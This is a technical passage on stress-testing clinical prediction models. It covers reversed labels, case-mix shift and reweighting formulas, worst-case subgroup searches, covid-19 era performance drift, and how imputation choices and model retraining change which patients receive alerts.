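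Reversed labels would explain many of the violations. The models would be predicting the chance of *not* having disease, which should fall as ST depression rises. Wu and colleagues report negative logistic regression weights for cholesterol and ST depression, which they interpret as a conflict with medical knowledge. Swapping the labels back would reverse the sign of every weight and turn each prediction *p* into 1 − *p*. The violations for blood pressure, cholesterol and ST depression would drop to zero. AUROC would stay at 0.871, because the labels and the ranking would both reverse.

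Not every result would improve. The weight for age would become negative, so logistic regression might start to violate the one rule it had satisfied. The violations for sex would remain because that rule does not depend on direction. For the random forest and the neural network, violations on ST depression would fall from 77% to at most roughly 23%, but the other rates could rise or fall.

Counting the labels in the pilot's file would show whether they are reversed. If they are, the rules detected a serious fault in the data that AUROC missed, but nobody had planted it.

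The same dataset has another error that barely affects measures of accuracy. Pattabhi shows that the dataset's documentation lists the four types of chest pain in reverse order, so patients labelled "asymptomatic" mostly had typical angina. In a sample of papers that interpreted models of these data, 32 stated how a type of chest pain affected risk, and 25 got the direction wrong. Nine papers that relied on the incorrect documentation also offered a medical explanation for the result.

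## Testing for sudden changes in the patient population

A frozen model can make more errors overall when the patients for whom it works badly become more common, even if its error rate stays the same for every kind of patient. To test how a model handles such a case-mix shift, evaluators change the proportion of each kind of patient in the test set without altering individual records.

For any measure that averages over patients, such as the error rate or the Brier score, one formula gives the effect:

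New average error = Σ q(g) × error(g)

Here g is a group of patients, q(g) is the group's share of the new population, and error(g) is the model's error rate in that group. Suppose a model misclassifies 40% of patients who arrive from other hospitals and 5% of everyone else. If transferred patients make up 2% of admissions, the overall error rate is:

0.02 × 40% + 0.98 × 5% = 5.7%

Then a neighbouring hospital closes its intensive-care unit, and the share of transferred patients rises to 30%:

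0.30 × 40% + 0.70 × 5% = 15.5%

The overall error rate has nearly tripled, although the model is no worse for either group. An evaluator who knows the error rate for each group can calculate this increase before it happens.

AUROC needs a different version because it compares pairs of patients, who may come from different groups:

New AUROC = Σ q₁(g) × q₀(h) × AUROC(g, h)

The shares q₁ and q₀ are each group's share of the patients with and without the outcome, respectively. AUROC(g, h) is the probability that the model gives a patient with the outcome from group g a higher score than a patient without it from group h. Subgroup results usually cover only comparisons within the same group, so they aren't enough for this calculation.

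### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that each group's error rate stays the same, but if the groups are broad, the patients within them can change. For example, transfers might once have been mostly stable surgical patients and now be mostly patients in shock.

The assumption also fails if the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a covid-19 model trained on patients from before the vaccines, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once vaccination became widespread. Reweighting these earlier patients would not reveal the error, because none of them had been vaccinated.

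Once outcomes are known for the new patients, an evaluator can separate the two effects. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a standard decomposition, which for groups of patients becomes:

Change in error = Σ (q − p) × old error + Σ q × (new error − old error)

Here p is a group's old share. Suppose the error rate for transferred patients also rises from 40% to 50%. The overall rate is now 18.5%, which is 12.8 percentage points higher than at the start. The change in mix accounts for 9.8 points and the change within the group for 3.0. This split depends partly on convention. If the second term used the old shares, the change within the group would account for only 0.2 points, because transferred patients were rare before the shift.

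### Splitting by date and by hospital

Some tests use a real change in the patient population. The evaluator trains the model on patients from before a known event, then tests it, without updating it, on patients from after the event. For example, to study the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic, Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues trained models on 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019 (*Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, 2024).

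A random split can't test for sudden changes in the patient population because it puts patients from every month into both the training and test sets. *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests* compares random splits with a split by date for predicting death in covid-19 patients. Models did worse when trained on patients up to October and tested on those from November and December than when evaluated with repeated random splits (P = 0.016).

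The evaluator also needs a later period without the event, to see how much performance changes anyway. Uddin and colleagues made this comparison by testing their frozen mortality model separately on 6,142 stays from 2017–2019 and 4,753 from 2020–2022, a period that included the pandemic. The AUROC was similar in both periods, so the model ranked patients about equally well, but its calibration might still have worsened. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes models of acute kidney injury that ranked patients about equally well for nine years while their predicted risks became less accurate.

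A test over a long period can also miss a brief shift. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared the distribution of the model's outputs before and during the pandemic and detected no overall shift. When they repeated the comparison in 14-day windows, they detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

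The choice of split date also determines which changes a test measures. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) reports a substantial temporal gap in performance on patients admitted after 2021. Its training data cover 2012 to 2021, which includes the start of the pandemic, so the test measures later changes. An evaluator who uses any split by date assumes that the next sudden change will resemble the past one. To attribute a loss in performance to the event, the evaluator must also assume that nothing else important changed at the same time.

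Holding out whole hospitals tests a model on a different patient mix without waiting for a sudden change to occur. In the same 2026 paper, the researchers trained a model on eICU hospitals in the US Northeast and South and tested it on those in the West and Midwest. This design assumes that the held-out hospitals differ from the training hospitals in much the same way as the hospital that will use the model does.

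How well a model transfers between hospitals can depend on the direction of the move. Subasri and colleagues found that models could be moved successfully from academic to community hospitals, but moving them from community to academic hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. One successful transfer is therefore weak evidence that a model will work in any new hospital.

Large hospitals can also dominate the pooled result. Li and colleagues' heart-failure model had an AUROC of 0.849 on held-out patients from the hospital where it was developed and a pooled AUROC of 0.804 across 208 eICU hospitals. When they resampled whole hospitals and weighted each one equally, the AUROC was 0.788. The pooled result therefore slightly overstated how well the model performed in an average hospital. Seeing how poorly it performed in the worst ones would require results for individual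 hospitals.

### Reweighting a test set

Weights can also imitate a shift that has not happened yet:

1. Divide the test patients into groups and calculate each group's current share.
2. Choose the shares to test, such as 30% transferred patients.
3. Give each patient a weight equal to the group's new share divided by its old share.
4. Recalculate the performance measures with these weights.

In a test set of 1,000 patients, the 20 transferred patients each get a weight of 0.30 ÷ 0.02 = 15, and the other 980 get 0.70 ÷ 0.98 = 0.71. The weighted error rate is 15.5%, as before. However, 20 patients now supply 30% of the result, so it is much less precise. A common approximation for the number of equally weighted patients that would give the same precision is:

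Effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,000² ÷ 5,000 = 200

If the model misclassified 8 of the 20 transferred patients, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate in this group runs from about 22% to 61%. The overall error rate after the shift could therefore be from 10% to 22%, even if the 5% error rate for everyone else were exact. A more precise estimate requires more transferred patients.

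Reweighting assumes that the chosen groups capture every difference that affects the model's errors, and that the error rate within each group stays the same. The test set must also contain patients from every group, because reweighting cannot add missing groups. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that emergency department data cannot reliably predict a model's performance in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

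### Searching for the worst subgroup

An evaluator may not know which group to make more common. Subbaswamy and colleagues developed a method that searches for it:

1. Choose the variables whose distribution must stay the same, Z, and those that may change, W.
2. Choose the size of the subgroup, as a share s of all patients.
3. Train a second model to estimate the first model's average error, μ(W, Z), for each kind of patient.
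4. Among patients with the same Z, select the share s with the highest estimated error.
5. Calculate the clinical model's error in the selected patients, with a correction for mistakes in the second model.

In symbols, the search finds the largest possible value of:

Worst-case error = (1 ÷ s) × E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)]

The function h is 1 for selected patients and 0 for the rest, and its average must equal s at every value of Z.

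In the example of the transferred patients, suppose that transfer status is the only variable and may change freely. The worst 2% of patients are then the transferred ones, with an error rate of 40%. The worst 10% also include some ordinary patients, which lowers the error rate to 12%. An increase in the share of transferred patients from 2% to 30% corresponds to the worst 6.7%, because 2 ÷ 6.7 ≈ 30%.

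Keeping Z fixed lets the evaluator study a change in medical practice without changing the patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this for a sepsis model trained on emergency patients at one hospital. They kept demographics and sepsis status fixed and let the decision to order laboratory tests vary. Of the 10,000 patients in the evaluation set, 11% had been tested. Among the 39% for whom the model performed worst, 23% had been tested.

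A second hospital in the same network had similar patients but actually tested 23% of them. The model's accuracy there was lower than at the first hospital and roughly equal to the estimate for the worst 39%. This agreement is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and a real change in testing might not be the worst possible one. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never predicted it would be 97.9% accurate.

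The model failed in the smaller, worse-performing subgroups of selected patients because test orders were less closely linked to sepsis there. It would therefore do badly in hospitals that test widely instead of selectively. However, doubling the testing rate reduced its performance only slightly.

The method assumes that the second model estimates the errors well and that all relationships apart from the chosen one stay the same. It needs a lot of data to evaluate very small subgroups. The second model may also underestimate the errors for the few patients where they are very high, which would make the worst case look better than it is.

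### Searching for the worst plausible shift

It is hard to know what size of subgroup is realistic. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (Thams, Oberst and Sontag, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simulation in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. Healthy patients with a test and sick patients without one therefore make up 27% of all patients. For any size below 27%, the worst subgroup consists entirely of these patients, which would mean that doctors test every healthy patient and no sick ones, as no hospital does.

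Their alternative is to describe the change itself and limit its size. The evaluator picks a process that could change, such as test ordering, and adds a shift δ to its log-odds:

Log-odds of a test = current log-odds + δ

In the simulation, Thams and colleagues used the same δ for all patients and varied it between −2 and 2. The testing rate ranged from 5% to 73% for healthy patients and from 27% to 95% for sick ones, with doctors testing sick patients more often at every value of δ. A small increase in testing slightly improved the model's predictions, but a large increase made them worse. Reducing testing harmed the predictions more than increasing it did.

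An evaluator could estimate the error at each δ by reweighting patients, but large shifts produce enormous weights. Thams and colleagues use an approximation instead:

Error after shift ≈ current error + a × δ + ½ × b × δ²

The slope *a* is the average covariance between the model's error and test ordering among similar patients. If the model makes larger errors for tested patients than for similar untested ones, *a* is positive and a little more testing increases the average error. The curvature *b* describes how the slope changes as testing changes. Both come from the existing data. Even when many processes change together, a computer can quickly find the worst combination of changes.

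The main experiment used artificial images of faces, not patients. Over 100 repetitions, the approximation found shifts that lowered a classifier's accuracy from 91.2% to an average of 87.4%. A search based on reweighting found milder shifts, under which the true accuracy was 88.9% but the estimated accuracy was 82.1%. Such a search probably favours shifts whose estimated accuracy is low because a few data points have very large weights. An evaluator who searches by reweighting should therefore check the result on fresh data.

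The approximation is accurate only for small shifts, and the evaluator must have data on the variables that change. The result also depends on which changes the evaluator allows for. Thams and colleagues warn that a reassuring worst case can give false confidence if the evaluator did not allow for the real change.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

The covid-19 pandemic is still the main natural experiment on sudden case-mix shift. Within a few weeks, hospitals cancelled planned operations and filled with patients who had a new disease.

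In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system, with at most one alert per patient per day. They aligned the hospitals by the date of each hospital's first covid-19 case.

| Time relative to first covid-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
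|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between three weeks before and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while the number of alerts rose by 43%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

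The departure of healthier patients explains only part of this. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, 953 daily alerts among 6,634 patients would have been 14%, not 21%. The other 410 daily alerts must have come from new patients or from higher scores among the kinds of patients already there.

Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the figures do not show that its predictions got worse. Many of the extra alerts may have been justified, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalized with covid-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But the alerts increased the workload whether or not they were justified, and staff had procedures designed for bacterial sepsis. A case-mix test should therefore report alerts per day as well as the error rate.

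### Where performance held and where it fell

*Predicting clinical outcomes among hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (Galanter, Rodríguez-Fernández and colleagues, 2021) tested eight published models on 207 patients admitted to a Chicago hospital between May and August 2020. All eight models came from China, most from Wuhan, and the researchers did not retrain them. Three did well, with AUROCs of 0.84, 0.84 and 0.89, although the researchers had expected the models to fail. The other five had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.73. Only 21 of the 207 patients died, so these figures are imprecise.

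One of the failures shows how a simple rule can stop working when the patient mix changes. A decision tree from Wuhan predicted death for anyone whose lactate dehydrogenase (LDH), a marker of tissue damage, was above 365 U/L. Average LDH was 274 U/L in the Wuhan patients but 386 U/L in the Chicago patients, so the tree predicted death for a large share of the Chicago patients at its first split. Its AUROC was 0.69.

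The performance of the hospital's own mortality model fell from 0.98 to 0.84. Much of this drop is probably due to overfitting rather than the passage of time, because the 0.98 came from the 309 patients used to train the model, of whom only 38 died.

A larger and more recent study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, also found that performance declined, in a model the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find patients at high risk of hospitalization or death. Between 2016 and 2021, the model's sensitivity and precision fell and its false-positive rate rose, with especially marked changes during the pandemic. The combined outcome also became rarer, which alone could explain the lower precision, but not the changes in sensitivity and false-positive rate if the threshold stayed the same.

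Different measures can move in opposite directions. *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* describes a model by Duckworth and colleagues that predicts which emergency patients will be admitted. After the pandemic began, its AUROC fell but its AUPRC rose, so an evaluator who reported only AUPRC would have concluded that the model had improved. The paper attributes both changes to a shift in the outcome.

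### A model pretrained on health records

Newer models often start from a foundation model, a large network that developers train on general health records before adapting it to particular predictions. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained such a model, with about a billion parameters, on MIMIC-IV patients from 2008 to 2019. They applied it to patients at the University of Chicago during the pandemic. The table gives AUROCs for predictions after the first 24 hours in hospital.

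| Outcome | Boston, frozen network | Chicago, frozen network | Chicago, network tuned on Boston patients | Chicago, network tuned on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.902 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of over 7 days | 0.783 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Later intensive care | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Later ventilation | 0.853 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

Predictions of death were almost as good as before, but predictions of intensive care became little better than chance. Burkhart and colleagues suggest that death is a distinct event with similar warning signs everywhere, whereas intensive care depends on free beds and local policy. If so, the link between inputs and outcome had changed, and reweighting the Boston patients would not have predicted the failure. Pretraining on many records did not prevent it. Tuning on patients from the first weeks of the pandemic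 in Chicago greatly improved predictions of intensive care and ventilation but slightly worsened the other two.

The researchers also used an algorithm to flag unusual patients. It flagged 48% of stays in Chicago but only 9% in Boston. Yet the frozen network predicted death slightly better for flagged Chicago patients (0.874) than for unflagged ones (0.856). Whether the network stayed accurate depended much more on which outcome it was predicting than on how unusual the patient looked.

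Recording practices may explain part of these results. The average Chicago record had 405 entries from the first day, compared with 97 in Boston. In Boston, long records belonged mostly to the flagged patients, 87% of whom were in intensive care within 24 hours. A network trained there could have learned to associate a long record with intensive care, which would be misleading in Chicago. The hospital, the period and the recording practices all changed together, so their separate effects are unknown. Data on Chicago patients from before the pandemic would have helped to distinguish them.

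### When patients and missing data change together

The patients and the recorded data often change at the same time. In the Chicago covid-19 study, Galanter and colleagues compared the 309 patients admitted before 9 May 2020 with the 207 admitted later. The later patients were about three years younger and had higher white-cell counts. Doctors had also changed which tests they ordered:

| Test | Missing in earlier patients | Missing in later patients |
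|---|---|---|
| Ferritin | 7.1% | 17.4% |
| LDH | 16.5% | 27.5% |
| Procalcitonin | 16.8% | 32.9% |
| D-dimer | 40.8% | 27.5% |

The researchers suggest that doctors became more confident in judging a patient's prognosis and ordered fewer tests for markers of inflammation, but worried more about blood clots, which D-dimer tests help to detect.

The researchers did not impute missing values. They report that the external models each failed to score between 17% and 31% of the later patients, although the patient counts they give for each model imply 20% to 32%. Published models in general would probably fail for more patients, because the researchers had excluded any model that could score no more than 60% of patients. Each AUROC covers only the patients that the model could score, so the AUROCs are based on different groups of patients. The model with the best AUROC, 0.89, could not score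 almost a third of patients, which a hospital looking only at the AUROC would not know.

Subasri and colleagues found a similar problem at one Toronto hospital, where the numbers of BNP and D-dimer blood tests performed changed in 2015 and 2018. AUROC fell by about 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease after both changes, and by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change. The reported margins of error account for variation between five training runs but not for the uncertainty from small patient groups, so the largest losses may be partly due to chance. An upgrade of the troponin test at two other hospitals caused no detectable shift.

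### Attributing the loss to each shift

An evaluator can measure the effects of patient mix and missing data by testing every combination of the two. Suppose the hospital with the transferred patients also stops measuring lactate. Without lactate values, the model's error rate rises from 40% to 60% for transferred patients and from 5% to 6% for everyone else.

| Patient mix | Lactate available | Lactate missing |
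|---|---|---|
| 2% transferred | 5.7% | 7.1% |
| 30% transferred | 15.5% | 22.2% |

The new mix alone adds 9.8 percentage points, and the missing test alone adds 1.4. Together they add 16.5, which is 5.3 more than the sum. The extra loss arises because lactate matters most for the patients who have become more common:

Interaction = both shifts − new mix only − missing test only + neither = 22.2 − 15.5 − 7.1 + 5.7 = 5.3

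An evaluator who ran only the two separate tests would miss nearly a third of the loss. Li and colleagues, for instance, found that weighting hospitals equally lowered AUROC by 0.016 and that masking 15% of observations lowered it by 0.014. Because they ran these tests separately, we cannot tell whether both changes together would lower AUROC by 0.030 or more.

There is no single correct way to divide the interaction between the two causes. The missing test seems to account for 6.7 points of the loss if the patient mix changes first, but only 1.4 if the test disappears first. Averaging the two orders attributes 4.0 points to the missing test and 12.5 to the mix. Reporting the interaction separately is more informative, because the hospital could remove it by fixing either problem.

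For a change that has already happened, the evaluator can build a chain of comparisons between old and new patients:

1. Measure the frozen model's performance on the old patients.
2. Reweight the old patients to match the new mix, using only characteristics that staff always record, such as age and type of admission. Weights based on laboratory results would mix the two shifts together.
3. Delete values from the reweighted records until their gaps match those of the new patients.
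4. Compare the result with the model's actual performance on the new patients.

The difference between steps 1 and 2 estimates the effect of the patient mix, and the difference between steps 2 and 3 estimates the effect of the missing data. Any remaining difference at step 4 comes from a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, or from differences that the first three steps did not capture. As with any deletion test, the evaluator has to assume something about why values go missing.

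This method works only if the new records have more missing results than the old ones. In Chicago, LDH results became less common and D-dimer results more common, and the evaluator can't add results for D-dimer tests that doctors never ordered. The evaluator would have to delete LDH results from the earlier records and D-dimer results from the later ones until both groups had similar gaps. The comparison would then isolate the other changes, but for a model with less information than the real one.

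Shifts in patient mix and in recording sometimes end at different times, which helps to separate their effects. In the surgical data described in *Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic*, the first wave brought fewer planned operations and sicker patients. Anaesthetists also recorded the ASA score, a rating of a patient's health before surgery, more often. After the second wave, the patient mix had almost returned to normal, but anaesthetists were still recording the score more often. A model's performance in that later period would therefore mostly reflect the change in recording.

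An apparent change in the patients can also be a change in the data. Singh and colleagues moved a model that predicts unplanned readmissions from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average and by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. Their tests detected both a shift in the inputs and a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and the number of earlier emergency visits was the leading explanation for both.

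The researchers suspected that the variable meant different things at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals' software had extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the input shift no longer caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup. A smaller loss could remain, because the tests do not always detect real shifts. In one of their simulations with 8,000 records from each population, the test for a changed link detected a real change only 56% of the time.

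## Reading stress tests alongside standard performance metrics

Stress tests and standard measures often lead to different conclusions about the same model. The benchmark's channel-wise LSTM had an AUROC of 0.861 when Röösli and colleagues reproduced it, but in tests by Pias and colleagues, the same design detected only 22.4% of the cases with one abnormal vital sign. Both results can be correct because AUROC and the detection rate measure different things.

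| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Whether patients with the outcome tend to score higher than those without it | Wrong risk levels, failures in rare groups, changes in who gets an alert |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match outcome rates | Poor ranking, and errors that cancel out within a group |
| Sensitivity at the alert threshold | The share of patients with the outcome who set off an alert | False alarms, late alerts, which patients the model misses |
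| Scenario pass rate | Whether the model gives the expected answer in conditions that are rare in ordinary test data | How common those conditions are, and whether the expected answer is right |
| Change in score from the seed record | Whether the model reacts to a change, and in which direction | Whether the risk was right before or after the change |
| Overlap of alert lists | How many flagged patients change when the model or its preprocessing changes | Which list is better |

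A risk score's sensitivity can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated over time windows or hospital stays. *PGP-Clinical-TimeKAN* (2026) evaluates a score based on forecasts of a patient's future measurements. With alerts in 5% of all time windows, the score detected 10.1% of the windows that preceded the outcome but 32.3% of the hospital stays that included it, because one alert is enough to count a stay as detected. Reports of sensitivity should therefore state which unit they use.

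### Similar AUROCs, different alerts

In October 2026, Siddappa and colleagues published a study of whether the choice of imputation method changes which patients get a sepsis alert. They used all 40,336 patients in PhysioNet 2019, with 28,235 for training and 12,101 for testing. Nine pipelines filled in missing values in different ways, and a tenth left them missing for XGBoost to handle. The researchers trained an XGBoost model with the same settings for each pipeline. A patient's score was the highest hourly risk during the stay, and each pipeline flagged the 10% of test patients with the highest scores, or 1,211 people.

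They compared the lists with the Jaccard index:

J = patients on both lists ÷ patients on at least one list

Eight of the nine imputation methods estimate missing values from patterns in the training data, using anything from a simple mean to a neural network. These eight "reconstruction" methods form 28 pairs. In 22 of the pairs, the AUROCs did not differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, and the largest difference was 0.011. Yet the alert lists in those 22 pairs had a Jaccard index of only 0.518 to 0.750, where 1 means the lists are identical and 0 means they have no patients in common.

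Suppose an intensive-care unit has 100 beds and its software flags ten patients. If two pipelines agree on *x* of the ten, the lists contain 20 − *x* different people, so:

J = x ÷ (20 − x)

Two lists of ten patients that share seven have an index of 7 ÷ 13 = 0.54, and two that share eight have an index of 0.67. Changing the imputation method would replace about three of the ten patients at the low end of the reported range and one or two at the high end. The ninth method, carrying the last observation forward, had an overlap of only 0.40 to 0.45 with every other pipeline, so switching to or from it would replace about four patients. Two lists drawn at random would share one patient on average, for an index of 0.05.

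AUROC does not reflect these differences because it does not depend on how patients without sepsis are ranked relative to one another. About seven in ten of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. If the seven non-septic patients on a list of ten swapped scores with seven non-septic patients further down the ranking, AUROC would not change, but the old and new lists would share only three patients (J = 3 ÷ 17 = 0.18).

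Two pipelines may differ in how well they rank patients even when the difference is not significant. Uddin and colleagues used a stricter standard, calling two models equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUROC lay within ±0.01. A pair that differs by 0.011 fails that test however narrow its interval is. Still, differences this small seem unlikely to explain why up to a third of a list was replaced.

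A bigger limitation is that Siddappa and colleagues used a single random seed, so we don't know how much retraining the same pipeline would change a list. Even the two most similar methods, a neural network trained on noisy inputs and an average of five draws from such a network, produced lists with an overlap of only 0.750. Some of the disagreement between the other methods may therefore come from training noise rather than imputation.

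### Which list is better?

The Jaccard index treats the two lists symmetrically, so judging which one is better requires data on outcomes. The published figures allow a rough comparison between carrying the last observation forward and MIDA, the averaging method just described. The lists from these two methods had a Jaccard index of 0.424.

| Flagged by | Patients (approximate) | Patients with sepsis | Share with sepsis |
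|---|---|---|---|
| Both pipelines | 721 | 249 | 35% |
| Only last observation carried forward | 490 | 111 | 23% |
| Only MIDA | 490 | 74 | 15% |

Four in five of the patients on only one list did not have sepsis. Siddappa and colleagues rightly conclude that switching pipelines mostly exchanges one set of false alarms for another, but this understates the effect on septic patients. Carrying values forward caught 360 of the 880 septic patients and MIDA caught 323, a net difference of 37. However, 185 septic patients, a fifth of the total, got an alert from only one of the two pipelines.

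Carrying values forward looks better in this comparison and also had a higher AUROC. However, the septic patients that only this method flagged got their alerts late, a median of five hours before the first hour labelled as sepsis, compared with 22 to 26 hours for those that both pipelines flagged. We can't tell from the lists alone whether the method is picking up real deterioration or repeating an old abnormal result through hours when nobody took a new measurement.

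### The kidney-injury experiment

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) had already reported that equally good models can behave differently. One of its examples is a model that predicts acute kidney injury within the next 48 hours, based on data from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. The researchers trained 15 versions, using three types of recurrent network with five random seeds each. On ordinary test data the versions performed nearly equally, with a normalized AUPRC between 34.59 and 36.61.

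The stress tests changed features of the records that reflect hospital routine more than the state of a patient's kidneys. Staff usually measure creatinine, the blood marker that defines kidney injury, in a broad set of morning tests. For patients who need closer watching, they often order a smaller set at other hours. A model can therefore learn to treat the hour and the accompanying tests as signs of risk. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this in two ways:

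1. They shifted every patient's record by a fixed number of hours, so that a morning test appeared to take place at another time of day.
2. They shifted the record and also removed all blood tests outside the basic set used to monitor the kidneys.

Performance fell and varied more across the 15 versions, especially when the researchers made both changes. In a closer comparison of two LSTMs that differed only in their random seed, one was far more sensitive to the changes than the other. Each model's alert decision flipped for some patients at some times, but these flips mostly didn't overlap between the two models.

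The fall in performance is not clear evidence of a fault, because kidney function varies somewhat over the day and the deleted blood tests contained real medical information, as the researchers acknowledge. The difference between the two LSTMs is stronger evidence, because they had the same design, training data and ordinary test performance. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the time of day did just as well on ordinary data, so the models did not need this cue.

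D'Amour and colleagues conclude, partly from similar experiments with language models, that a stress test result applies only to the trained copy tested, not to every model of that type. A hospital should therefore test the exact copy it plans to use and repeat the test after any retraining. A researcher comparing LSTMs with transformers needs to test several copies of each. Pias and colleagues trained three copies of each model and averaged the results. Averaging works for comparing designs but can hide a copy that performs badly.

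### Later evidence on models that disagree

Researchers now often call conflicting predictions from equally good models "predictive multiplicity". *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) describes how a patient could be sent to intensive care based on one model's prediction but only monitored based on another's.

Disagreement between models can be concentrated in certain patient groups, although it is hard to say which. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports that a random forest and a logistic regression disagreed in 5.7% of patient subgroups. Among five models, at least one pair disagreed in 42.4% of subgroups. Comparing more pairs could by itself produce an increase of this size. Five models form ten pairs, and if each pair disagreed independently in 5.7% of subgroups, at least one pair would be expected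 to disagree in 44%. The ranking of subgroups by disagreement also had almost no correlation between the validation and test data (0.03), so a hospital shouldn't rely on such a ranking without checking it in new patients.

A striking recent result concerns an update that improved every standard measure. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated updates to a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted, three hours after they arrive in an emergency department. They retrained one version on its existing inputs and added laboratory results to the inputs of another. About 17% of the 78,475 visits had no laboratory results by the three-hour mark. Each version flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk.

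| Measure | Retrained on old inputs | Laboratory results added |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.767 | 0.802 |
| Calibration error, patients without laboratory results | 0.112 | 0.040 |
| Admitted patients flagged, all | 35.9% | 38.4% |
| Admitted patients flagged, without laboratory results | 18.8% | 4.2% |

The new version had learned to assign untested patients a lower risk of admission. Calibration improved because these patients are, on average, less likely to be admitted. But the model was no better at predicting which untested patients would be admitted, so nearly all of them ranked below the tested patients and dropped off the list. The results were almost the same at a second hospital, where the share of untested admitted patients on the list fell from 22.6% to 4.9%.

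For each additional untested patient it missed, the new version flagged about three more tested patients who were later admitted. Doctors often order tests because they already expect to admit someone, so they may learn little from the extra alerts. An alert about a patient whom nobody has examined closely could be more useful. The study measured missed alerts, not harm to patients, so it doesn't show which effect matters more.

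### Steady scores and responsive scores

An evaluator can also compare a model's scores for one patient over time. CAREBench is a benchmark that rewards scores for staying steady. Its creators, Keoliya, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Prediction of Adverse Events in Medical Time-Series Data*, argue that a risk score that jumps around without new medical evidence loses the trust of staff and adds to alarm fatigue. They measure instability as the average speed at which the score changes:

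Instability = average of |f(t) − f(t′)| ÷ |t − t′|

Here f(t) is the predicted risk at time t, and the average is over all pairs of times at most ten minutes apart. Keoliya and colleagues also count flips, which occur when the score crosses the alert threshold in either direction.

Models with higher AUROCs did not necessarily make more stable predictions. For predicting death in hospital, the language model Qwen3-32B had the highest AUROC of six models (0.861) but also the highest instability (0.30, compared with 0.03 or less for the others). For predicting dangerously high potassium, a version of GPT-2 that first forecasts the next entries in the record had almost zero instability and 0.31 flips per patient. Ordinary GPT-2 had 1.71 flips per patient but a slightly higher AUROC (0.812 against 0.784).

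Deterioration tests reward a model for raising its predicted risk when a patient gets worse, but CAREBench penalises rapid changes in predicted risk. Suppose a patient's oxygen saturation drops from 96% to 80% in ten minutes and the predicted risk rises from 5% to 35%. The prediction has changed by 0.30 in a sixth of an hour, or 1.8 per hour, which counts heavily against the model in CAREBench. A model whose prediction didn't change would get a perfect 0. Keoliya and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for real changes in a patient's condition. The measure also tends to be worse in datasets with frequent measurements, so comparing its values across datasets is risky.

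Pias and colleagues warn of a similar conflict during training. Developers sometimes make a model robust by limiting how much its output can change when its inputs change. This protects against noisy data but may make the model even less sensitive to a patient who is getting worse.

Which behaviour is right depends on what happened to the patient. A score should hardly move if a nurse repeats a blood pressure reading and gets 118 instead of 121, or if the software receives the same laboratory result twice. It should move quickly if the pressure falls to 75. An evaluator therefore needs two sets of comparisons, one in which nothing important has changed and one in which something has. The ratio of the two results is informative:

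Signal-to-noise ratio = average rise after deterioration ÷ typical change while stable

One model's score might rise by 0.04 when patients deteriorate and drift by 0.01 when they are stable, while another's rises by 0.30 but drifts by 0.20. The second model is more responsive, but its rise is only 1.5 times its drift, so many of its jumps don't reflect deterioration. The first model's rise is four times its drift, so it might work well with a lower threshold. Zeng and Zhang's experiment with language models allowed this kind of comparison because it included repeated and neutral information as well as worsening readings.

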